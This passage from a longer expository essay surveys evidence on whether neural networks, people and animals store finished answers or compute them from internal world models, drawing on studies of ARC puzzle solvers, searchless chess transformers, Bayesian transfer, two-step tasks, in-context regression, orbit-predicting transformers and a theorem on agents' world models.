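Another line of work tests very small networks on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, a network with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. The model has two parts that update separate internal states, one high-level and one low-level.

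The Tiny Recursive Model, also from 2025, uses a single network of at most 7 million parameters for both jobs. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it, the network keeps a current answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The simpler network did better, so the division into two parts probably wasn't the source of the first network's success. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise reports that later analyses attribute much of the gain to recurrence rather than the hierarchy. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) questions whether the smaller network reasons in a general way or benefits from assumptions suited to this set of puzzles, combined with extra computation at test time. This doubt is reasonable because the smaller network's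 training included many altered copies of the puzzles.

Even if recurrence is responsible, it could help in two ways. Reusing the same weights may make it easier for training to find a good solution, or the finished network may need the repeated steps to work out its answers. Comparing a recurrent network with a separately trained ordinary one mixes the two effects. To isolate the second, an experimenter has to compare one trained network's answers after one, four, 16 and more cycles.

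### Chess without search

Chess programs usually allow this comparison, because their search can run longer with the same weights. DeepMind's AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and a tree search that explores their consequences. *Stop Regressing* (2024) compares AlphaZero without search and with 400 simulated lines of play per move, and describes the version with search as substantially stronger.

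Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search altogether. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million games. This produced 15 billion values and took about 24 years of computer time, roughly a twentieth of a second per value. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the values directly.

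The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. On puzzles, it beat AlphaZero running without search. According to *Stop Regressing*, a different way of presenting the values in training closed the gap with AlphaZero at 400 simulations. Calculation that Stockfish did once, before training, therefore replaces much of the search otherwise needed during a game. This is amortised inference, with Stockfish's search as the slow procedure.

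However, the transformer must have found regularities in Stockfish's answers rather than storing them all in a plain table. Even at 32 bits per parameter, it holds about 8.6 billion bits, or a little over half a bit for each of the 15 billion values. It also plays well in positions that aren't in its training data. It may do some calculation of its own in its layers.

A similar transfer happens during the training of AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero. The search finds better moves than the network suggests, and training then teaches the network to suggest them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a 15-layer Leela network that, playing without search, won all five of its games against a human rated over 2100. In the full program, this network's suggestions are the starting point for a new search. A move that the program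 had to find by search at one stage of training can therefore be stored in the network at a later stage.

Guez and colleagues anticipated this kind of case when they asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that learns from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. By their three standards, the transformer does well on new positions, but it can't benefit from extra computation because it has no way to run for longer.

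### When there is no budget to change

That last failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chess transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and the final layers are trained on the kind of input that the preceding ones produce. If play gets worse when an experimenter repeats or removes a layer, the reason may be that training never prepared the network for the change. A network could therefore carry out a genuine calculation in its layers and still fail both tests.

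If a network fails to improve with more steps, that is poor evidence that it stores answers, unless training prepared it to run for different numbers of steps. Gregor and LeCun trained their solver to stop after three steps, so a fourth could easily make its answer worse. The maze networks without recall also computed something useful before extra steps ruined it.

An engineer can always make the number of steps adjustable from outside the network, for example by writing a search program that uses the chess transformer to evaluate positions several moves ahead. The combined system would probably play better with more time. But the engineer would have supplied the rules of chess and the search procedure, so we couldn't tell from the improvement whether the transformer already contained either.

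## Changing one part of the task: transfer tests in people and animals

An experimenter can change one fact about the task and look at the system's first few answers. If the system stores that fact separately and works its answers out, a single update should correct every answer that depends on the fact. If it stores finished answers, most of the affected answers will be wrong until it relearns them. The test has to come before any feedback, because with enough practice a system that stores finished answers can also get them right.

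### Two changes to the detector

Take the gas-leak detector in setting A, and suppose repairs reduce leaks from 50% to 10%. In the generative model, only the probability $\pi$ changes. In the weighted sum, only the constant $w_0$ changes, from −13.86 to −16.06. In the table, every entry changes. (If the table gives whole percentages, 792 entries change and the rest stay at 0% or 100%.)

Now suppose the leak rate stays at 50%, but an engineer replaces the first sensor with one that fires 90% of the time when there is a leak, up from 80%, and still fires 20% of the time when there is none. Both $w_1$ and $w_0$ in the weighted sum must change, because both depend on $p_1$.

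| Change | Generative model (21 numbers) | Weighted sum (11) | Table (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks drop from 50% to 10% | 1 changes | 1 changes | 1,024 change |
| First sensor's hit rate rises from 80% to 90% | 1 changes | 2 change | 1,024 change |

These counts make the two compact forms look more alike than they are. If someone announces that the leak rate is now 10%, the 11 weights aren't enough to calculate the update. The constant should fall by 2.20 if the old rate was setting A's and by 6.90 if it was setting B's. Likewise, an announcement that the first sensor's hit rate is 90% means a change in setting A but not in setting B, where it was already 90%. A detector that adjusts correctly to such announcements must therefore store more than the 11 weights.

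A lookup table can handle a changed task if we add rules for adjusting its answers. After the leak rate drops from 50% to 10%, the procedure can look up the old answer, convert it to odds and divide by nine. For the new sensor, it can multiply the odds by 1.125 if the sensor fires and by 0.5 if it is silent. But a procedure with a rule for every possible change is applying Bayes' rule, starting from the old answers. Without such rules, the table would need separate entries for every possible announcement. If each of the 21 probabilities can be any whole percentage from 1 to 99, that is about $10^{45}$ entries, so the table can't exist.

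### Bayesian transfer

Psychologists similarly ask whether human perception works by Bayesian decision theory. In this theory, the ideal way to act on uncertain evidence is to combine prior probabilities with the evidence and choose the action with the best expected payoff. People often come close to this ideal, but Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that this is a necessary but weak test of whether people actually calculate this way. They show how a process very unlike Bayesian decision theory can still combine perceptual cues almost optimally.

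They propose testing transfer instead. A person who uses priors and evidence separately should be able to handle a new task in a familiar environment, or a familiar task in a new environment, without further learning. This resembles the earlier example of ten buildings and ten kinds of question. Changing only the environment can show that someone stores facts about it separately, but showing that other procedures can use the same facts requires a new task.

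Suppose people have to guess where a target is hidden along a line. They know from experience where targets tend to be, and a noisy cue gives a rough location. If both kinds of uncertainty follow bell curves, the best guess is a weighted average of the cue and the usual location, and the weight on the cue is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_c^2},$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the target's location and $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the cue. With a target variance of 4, a cue with variance 1 should get a weight of 80%, and a cue with variance 4 should get 50%. People could memorise these two weights from feedback. If the experimenter then introduces a cue with variance 16, anyone who uses the formula will drop to 20% at once, but someone with two memorised weights has no entry for it.

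In the first experiment of *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (2020), Kiryakova and colleagues trained participants with feedback on all four combinations of two target distributions and two levels of cue noise, then added a third, noisier cue. Participants using Bayesian inference should have immediately relied on the new cue less than on the earlier ones, whereas those using something like a lookup table should have needed extensive training to do so. *Are we really Bayesian?* (2024) describes the transfer that Kiryakova and colleagues found with this unfamiliar cue as trivial.

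*Are we really Bayesian?* reports that people transferred well in some other experiments. Two of these varied visual contrast, which everyone has a lifetime of experience with. In others, people had already used the same cues during learning, but with a different prior. In the paper's own experiments, transfer fell short of the ideal.

The successes are good evidence that people are not relying only on a table of answers learned in the laboratory. They are weaker evidence against stored answers in general, because someone who has spent decades looking at dim and bright objects may have learned suitable weights for all of them. *Are we really Bayesian?* raises a similar possibility, that human generalisation seems powerful only because the brain has evolved for so long to fit its surroundings.

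The failure isn't decisive either, because a defender of Bayesian inference can say that participants misjudged how noisy the new cue was and then made a correct inference from the wrong variance. To check this, an experimenter would have to measure separately how noisy participants thought the cue was.

### People who learn to infer

We would expect partial transfer if people answer with a learned mapping that is too limited to be accurate for every question. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) use this idea to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some studies and too little weight to the evidence in others, two errors that seem to contradict each other.

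In a well-known example of the first error, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that a Green cab caused an accident. The probability that the cab was Green is only 41%, because Green cabs are rare, but people often neglect the base rate and give a much higher figure.

One can measure both errors by fitting a weight to each source of information:

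$$\log(\text{judged odds}) = \alpha_P \log(\text{prior odds}) + \alpha_L \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over another, and in the cab problem it is 4 to 1 for Green. Bayes' rule gives the base rate and the likelihood ratio a weight of 1 each. Someone who gave the base rate half that weight would answer 63%.

Dasgupta's dissertation, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019), describes the theory and its tests in detail. The learned mapping is a small neural network that receives the prior probabilities, the reliability of the evidence and the evidence itself, and returns a probability for each possibility. Training brings its answers as close as possible, on average, to those of Bayes' rule over the questions it encounters. This is amortised inference, except that the hidden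 layer has only two units, so the network cannot answer every question well and becomes most accurate on those it encounters most often.

Dasgupta and colleagues first compared the network with data from 15 earlier experiments, in which people saw coloured balls drawn from one of two urns and judged which urn they came from. People generally gave the evidence too little weight, especially when the sample was larger or the urns were easier to tell apart. The two-unit network reproduced all three findings. A network with eight hidden units gave nearly exact Bayesian answers, so the smaller network's errors came from its limited capacity.

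They then ran a new experiment with 201 people. In each trial, a wheel of fortune selected one of two urns, and a ball came out of that urn. Participants saw the wheel's probabilities, the contents of both urns and the ball, and judged which urn the ball came from. For the first 80 trials, one group had wheels that strongly favoured one urn (70% to 90%) and urns with almost the same mixture of colours. The other group had nearly even wheels and urns with very different mixtures. Both groups then did the same 20 test trials.

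Participants could see every number they needed, so a person applying Bayes' rule should have given the same test answers after either kind of training. Dasgupta and colleagues predicted that each group would rely more on the source that had been informative in training. They also trained 20 copies of the network on each group's trials.

| | Weight on the base rate | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
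| People trained with informative wheels | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| People trained with informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Networks trained with informative wheels | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Networks trained with informative urns | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The differences are in the predicted direction but are much larger in the networks. If the wheel gives the left urn an 80% chance and the ball favours the right urn by 60 to 40, Bayes' rule gives the left urn 73%. With the weights in the table, the two groups of people would give it 72% and 67%, while the two groups of networks would give it 74% and 53%. Dasgupta didn't tune the network to match these numbers and reasonably claims only that it predicts the pattern. Still, people transferred much more of their knowledge of probability than a two-unit network did.

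The result could also occur if people apply Bayes' rule. Eighty trials with uninformative wheels might teach them to look less carefully at the wheel, and they could then reason correctly from a misread number. Training would then change how people read the question rather than how they calculate the answer, and the fitted weights don't show which of the two changed.

Training history also affects whether the network uses base rates. When Dasgupta trained it only on cab problems with the same base rate, it ignored the base rate. When the base rate was sometimes 85% and sometimes 15%, the network used it, but less than it should have. Fischhoff and colleagues had already found that people use base rates more when each person sees more than one. So if someone fails to adjust to a new base rate, one reason may be that the old one never varied, so they had no chance to learn how it affects the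 answer.

### Levers and the two-step task

Experimenters who study animals usually change the payoff. In the standard method, outcome devaluation, they first train an animal to press one lever for one flavour of pellet and a second lever for another. They then make one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, they give the animal both levers again but no pellets, so it can't learn anything new from pressing.

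An animal that represents which pellet each lever produces should avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour, while an animal that has stored only how good each lever has been should press both as before. Psychologists call the first model-based and the second model-free. We can call them a planner and a habit learner. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) report in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that animals pass this test early in training but can fail it after extensive practice, which many researchers interpret as a switch from planning to habit.

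An animal can take this test only a few times, so researchers developed the two-step task, which provides a similar test on every trial. The player chooses A or B. A leads to place $a$ and B to place $b$ on 70% of trials, and each leads to the other place on the remaining 30%. The player then makes a second choice and may receive a reward. The chances of reward change slowly over the session.

Trials with a rare outcome distinguish habit learners from planners. Suppose a player chooses A, lands in $b$ and gets a reward. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed A. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because the reward suggests that $b$ is a good place and B usually leads there.

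In this version of the task, planning brings hardly any more reward than habit. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner and a habit learner each received a reward on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found in simulations that planning does not improve accuracy. This is a practical problem in animal experiments, because animals often abandon a complicated strategy if a simple one works as well.

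Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version. Each choice leads to its usual place 80% of the time, and there is no second choice. One place gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swap every 50 trials. A player who always knew which place was better would get a reward on 68% of trials. The simulated planner got a reward on 64.9% and the habit learner on 59.4%.

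### Habits that look like plans

This version makes planning worthwhile but also easier to imitate. Akam and colleagues describe two learners that behave much like planners without ever predicting where a choice will lead.

The first treats the result of the last trial as part of its current situation. There are four possible results, and it learns by trial and error which choice works best after each:

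- After a reward in $a$, choose A.
- After no reward in $a$, choose B.
- After a reward in $b$, choose B.
- After no reward in $b$, choose A.

If this learner chooses A, lands in $b$ and gets a reward, it switches to B, as the planner does. It has four stored responses and doesn't need to update them when the places swap. An analyst can still tell it from a planner by looking at trials before the last one, which affect a planner's choices but not this learner's.

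The second learner is much harder to detect. It assumes that either $a$ or $b$ is currently the better place, updates the probability of each after every trial with Bayes' rule, and has a fixed response for each case. Like the planner, it draws on many past trials, and its rewards did not differ significantly from the planner's. Akam and colleagues distinguished the two by checking which learner's equations fitted the choices better. But they had simulated sessions of 10,000 trials and knew the exact equations, while people in the original task typically do about 200 trials.

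They don't think this undermines most of the human studies, because the participants had little time to discover such shortcuts and the experimenters had explained how the task worked. The problem is more serious for animals that train for a long time.

The second learner also does more than use stored answers. It has a compact model of how rewards behave and makes a new inference on every trial. Akam and colleagues describe its hidden state as a form of world model. The learner lacks only a representation of where A and B lead, because its fixed responses already include that information.

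The experimenter can also sometimes reverse the connections, so that A usually leads to $b$. The rule "after a reward in $a$, choose A" will then be wrong half the time, but a planner that keeps track of the connections can adjust. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) used reversals for this reason. A habit learner could still imitate the planner, but it would need a separate response for each combination of good place and current connections, which is harder to learn.

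### Changing rewards and connections separately

Besides planning or forming habits, a learner can store a partly finished calculation. The best-known proposal is the successor representation, which stores how often the learner can expect to visit each place in the future, starting from its present one.

Let $T$ contain the probabilities of moving from one place to the next under the learner's usual choices, and let $r$ list the reward in each place. The value of each place is the total reward the learner expects from there, with rewards further in the future counting less by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

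$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)\,r = Mr.$$

A planner stores $T$ and $r$ and calculates the whole sum when it needs to choose. A habit learner stores only $V$. The successor learner stores $M$ and $r$, so it only has to multiply them. As *Reward Bases* (2024) points out, this learner can calculate the new values immediately if a reward changes. But if a connection in $T$ changes, many entries of $M$ become wrong at once.

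Devaluation can't distinguish a planner from a successor learner, because both respond to a changed reward. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) therefore tested changes in rewards separately from changes in connections. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a simple form of the two tests. Participants first learn two three-item sequences, each ending in a reward. The sequence 1 → 3 → 5 might pay 10 dollars and 2 → 4 → 6 might pay 1 dollar, so people should prefer to start at 1.

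In the next phase, participants start from the middle items and never see 1 or 2. In the reward condition, the two payments swap, so 3 → 5 pays 1 dollar and 4 → 6 pays 10. In the connection condition, the last items swap places but keep their payments, so 3 → 6 pays 1 dollar and 4 → 5 pays 10. The participants then choose between starting at 1 and starting at 2. In both conditions, 3 is now worth 1 dollar and 4 is worth 10, so 2 is the better choice.

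| Learner | Stores | After rewards change | After connections change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit learner | $V$ | Still prefers 1 | Still prefers 1 |
| Successor learner | $M$ and $r$ | Switches to 2 | Still prefers 1 |
| Planner | $T$ and $r$ | Switches to 2 | Switches to 2 |

The successor learner fails in the connection condition because its stored prediction for item 1 is still that item 5 will follow. It can correct its predictions for items 3 and 4 from the new sequences, but not its prediction for item 1, because it hasn't started from there again.

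In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed connections. Stored predictions about future states explain this difference. A pure habit learner would fail both tests, and a pure planner would pass both. A fixed mixture of the two would do equally well on both tests, because the planner's share would adjust equally well in both conditions and the habit learner's share in neither. *Predictive representations*, a 2024 review, describes the general drawback of stored predictions, which is that storing the answers to certain questions makes those answers quick to obtain, but only those questions then get accurate answers.

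This intermediate result doesn't fit neatly into a choice between stored and worked-out answers. The tests show that a successor learner can vary rewards separately from everything else, but this doesn't separate a model from an inference procedure, because the matrix $M$ combines facts about which places lead where with the result of adding up many future steps. $M$ also depends on the learner's usual choices, so if new rewards make an unusual route the best one, $M$ may give the wrong values even though no connection has changed.

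A planner with a faulty memory for connections could also produce this uneven result, since people may find a new connection harder to notice or remember than a new payment. Good performance in the connection condition would be ambiguous too. A successor learner could mentally replay 1 → 3 followed by the new 3 → 6 between the second phase and the final choice, and so correct its prediction for item 1. It would then choose as a planner does, but it would have done the calculation before being asked to choose. To separate these cases, an experimenter has to control how much time people get before the choice as well as during it.

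## Distribution shift in trained networks

Mental replay complicates transfer tests in people, but a network with frozen weights can't rehearse between learning of a change and answering a question about it. As in people, a compact general model should still apply to situations that never came up in training, but stored answers should not.

Whether the prediction is fair depends on what has changed. Suppose training covered only 700 of the gas-leak detector's 1,024 patterns of readings. The other 324 are new inputs under the same rules, so Bayes' rule with the old probabilities still gives the right answers. If repairs make leaks rarer, the rules have changed, and a frozen detector can't adjust unless its input includes that information. Its errors wouldn't be evidence of stored answers, because a detector with a perfect model of the building before the repairs would make the same errors.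 To test a network fairly on changed rules, an experimenter has to supply the new information, either in the input or through further training.

### Inferring a rule from the prompt

Transformers can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using a problem where one can calculate the best possible answers.

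Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. An example consists of eight random numbers $x$ and a result $y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task, and the transformer must predict each $y$ from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ tasks from a bell curve, trained the transformer on only those tasks, then tested it on new tasks from the same bell curve.

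They compared the network with two ideal estimators. If only the $M$ training tasks can occur, the best estimate is an average of them, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far. If any task from the bell curve can occur, the best estimate is ridge regression:

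$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ contain the inputs and results of the examples so far.

The two estimators can differ widely when each task is a single slope. Suppose training included only slopes of −1 and 2, and the prompt comes from a new task with a slope of 0.6. Four examples at $x = 1$ all happen to give $y = 0.6$. The list estimator estimates a slope of 1.98, because 2 fits slightly better than −1 and four examples are enough to give it nearly all the weight. Ridge regression estimates 0.56. With more such examples, ridge regression approaches 0.6 and the list estimator approaches 2.

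With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's errors closely matched the list estimator's, which are low on the training tasks and high on new ones. With more training tasks, the network moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also tested the network on new tasks midway between two training tasks.

| Training tasks | Network's accuracy on the midway tasks |
|---|---|
| 32 | Same as the list estimator |
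| 1,024 | Better than the list estimator, worse than ridge regression |
| 32,768 | Same as ridge regression |

Extra training on the same tasks made networks more like the list estimator only up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, extra training made them more like ridge regression, even though the list estimator has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks and the networks' error stayed above it.

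Lack of space probably doesn't explain the change, since a list of 32,768 tasks has 262,144 numbers and a transformer of this shape has roughly 1.6 million weights. The network might still have stored the list imprecisely, so Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the list estimator with a small bell curve around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this estimator, which is good evidence that it doesn't store the list, even imprecisely.

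It is less clear whether a new $w$ counts as a new input or a changed rule. Every prompt follows the general rule that $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus noise, but the weights $w$ differ from prompt to prompt. The tests kept the general rule fixed, so we can't learn from them how the network would handle a curved relationship.

### Fit against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on predicting the next ball from an urn after several draws. In all three, the network behaved like a predictor limited to the training tasks, like one that allows for every possible task, or like a mixture of the two. They explain why training produces the first kind of behaviour or the second.

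They treat training as a contest between these predictors, in which a better fit to the data counts in favour of a predictor and complexity counts against it. After $N$ training steps, the log-odds in favour of the list predictor are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\left(K_{\text{list}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{general}}^{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the list predictor's average error is on the training tasks. Each $K$ is an estimate of a predictor's description length, obtained by compressing its code and data with several programs and taking the smallest result. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were fitted to the network's behaviour.

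Early in training, $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the general predictor has the advantage. Later, the list predictor's better fit can outweigh its length, with the switch occurring at $\eta = 0$. This explains an odd earlier finding that networks sometimes learn to handle new tasks and then lose that ability with more training. If $\alpha$ were one half, doubling the complexity term with the same $\Delta L$ would quadruple the training time needed to reach the switch.

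The formula fits very well. For regression, its predictions explained 97% of the variation in the network's outputs on average, including under training conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues hadn't used for fitting. Their findings about long training, however, disagree with those of Raventós and colleagues. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in the urn task, even networks trained on very many tasks drifted slowly towards the list predictor. Raventós and colleagues had trained a smaller regression network for four times as long as usual without seeing the threshold move. Both findings could be right, because the formula allows the switch to take impractically long when the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

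The parameter $\beta$ helps determine how many extra bits of complexity an improvement in fit can offset. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it from the network's behaviour, unlike the exchange rate between length and computing time, and the estimated penalty fell as they widened the network. They acknowledge that compressed code is only a rough guide to how hard a function is for a transformer to implement. Even a perfect guide would predict only which function training produces, not how to divide that function into a model and an inference procedure.

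### Two priors or two procedures

One can describe the change in the regression network as a change of model alone, where the procedure is always Bayes' rule and only the prior changes. The prior is uniform over the $M$ training tasks when $M is small, and Gaussian over all tasks when $M$ is large.

One can also describe this as a change of procedure. A network trained on few tasks compares the prompt with stored tasks and averages the ones that match, while a network trained on many tasks solves a set of linear equations. The formula for the solution, ridge regression, contains no list of tasks, and its only trace of a prior is the term $\sigma^2 I$, which an engineer could reasonably treat as part of the code.

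At both ends of the range, the two descriptions give the same answers to every prompt, so testing on new tasks can't distinguish them. Raventós and colleagues call the network's behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the network doesn't use the distribution of training tasks as its prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether the behaviour is Bayesian depends on which assumptions one allows.

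The middle of the range is more promising. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, training fixes how much weight each predictor gets, and the prompt doesn't change it. Bayes' rule with a mixed prior would adjust the weights to fit the prompt. For the four examples with $y = 0.6$ and equal starting weights on the list and the bell curve, a fixed mixture gives 1.27, halfway between the two estimates. Bayes' rule gives 0.56, because the examples are over a million times more probable under the bell curve than under the list.

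A network that answered 1.27 would not be applying Bayes' rule to a mixed prior. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to prompts from the training tasks, where the difference is harder to see, and left new tasks to later work. But the test would rule out only exact inference. A defender of the single procedure could still say that the network applies Bayes' rule within each half of the prior but fails to reweight the halves.

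### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) supplied the new information through further training. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its $R^2$ on new solar systems was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its error was about a thousandth that of a rule that assumed the planet did not move.

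Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits very well, so accuracy doesn't show that the network uses Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the network generalizes when it learns a new task from few examples. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and in each dataset the quantity to predict was a different simple function of a planet's Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits.

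If the network represents orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies should usually make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. They often didn't, and they also made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

A more concrete test used the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. After further training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for formulas that fit its predictions. Five random samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance.

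Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a single network made every prediction, so it seems safer to say that the predictions follow no simple formula.

In the main simulation, the force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass can barely be inferred from the planet's path, because the planets are far lighter than their sun and don't attract each other. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force values from each test orbit in the further training. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, and got nearly the same results. Missing information alone therefore doesn't explain the failure.

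Their comparison system was a nearest-neighbour method that received the true state directly. It is close to a lookup table, since it finds the two most similar stored examples and averages their forces. The formula search still recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The test detects whether a system groups cases by the right variables, and a system can do that while storing its answers.

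They obtained similar results with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. After further training to report the whole board, a network often reported a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. It seemed to have recovered enough of the board to predict the next move. The original training did teach the networks something about the board, since it also helped with new questions. A transformer trained to predict moves could then learn to say which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one starting from random weights.

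### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the orbit network caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so before training the network had no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that in the trained network, the best linear map from tokens to true positions had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, they say, the network couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces. They concede that it could have stored positions nonlinearly, and its very accurate predictions suggest that it had the information in some form.

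They trained new networks on a simpler set of orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions each network received and looked for two kinds of quantity in its activations.

| Past positions visible | $R^2$ for forces | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
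| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately because a long record averages out noise.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2,$$

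where $a$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ has to work out something very close to $a$ to predict well. Limiting the context to two positions therefore nearly guarantees that forces will appear inside an accurate network.

Both networks have compact models that fit orbits, but they should perform differently under some shifts. If a collision knocks a planet onto a new course, the input is new but the law of gravity is unchanged. The two-position network can continue correctly once it has two positions from after the collision, but the 100-position network has a record that fits no single ellipse. If the sun instead lost half its mass, both networks would probably fail, because every orbit in their training had the same strength of gravity. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would handle unfamiliar situations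 better, but their evidence comes from reading activations, not from a test of this kind.

### What a competent agent must encode

The orbit study tests whether a network has learned a proposed model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that if an agent can achieve enough different multi-step goals, anyone who can query its behaviour can recover an approximate model of its environment.

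The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and can reach every state from every other. The probability $P$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ doesn't change over time. The agent uses its goal and the history so far to choose an action without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

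The recovery method asks the agent to bet on its environment. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability $P$. The experimenter offers a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways over ten presses:

- the door opens at most $r$ times, or
- the door opens more than $r$ times.

The agent has to commit to one of these, and its actions reveal which. A good agent bets on "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is large. If $P = 0.7$, the best agent switches at $r = 7$, because the chance of at most six openings is 35% and of at most seven is 62%. The experimenter raises $r$ from 0, notes where the switch happens, and estimates $P$ from it. More presses give a finer estimate. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

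Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.7$, this gives the following limits.

| Longest goal, $n$ | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best | Agent at least 10% as successful as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even a poor agent must therefore encode accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. When $P = 0.001$ and $n = 101$, the possible error for an agent in the better column is nearly five times $P$, so the agent might encode almost nothing about how often the event happens.

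The theorem also holds only for agents with goals that take more than one step. An agent that cares only about the next state has to know which action is most likely to reach it, but not how likely that action is to succeed. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 60% and 40% of the time or 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even if it always chooses the best action.

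In an experiment, agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions completely failed at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly or can't see the whole state, though its estimates are less accurate for those that choose randomly.

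This result is stronger than most signatures provide, because the agent's choices determine the probabilities regardless of its architecture or training. The detector behaved similarly when any of its sensors could go missing, because answering a wider range of questions ruled out either setting A or setting B.

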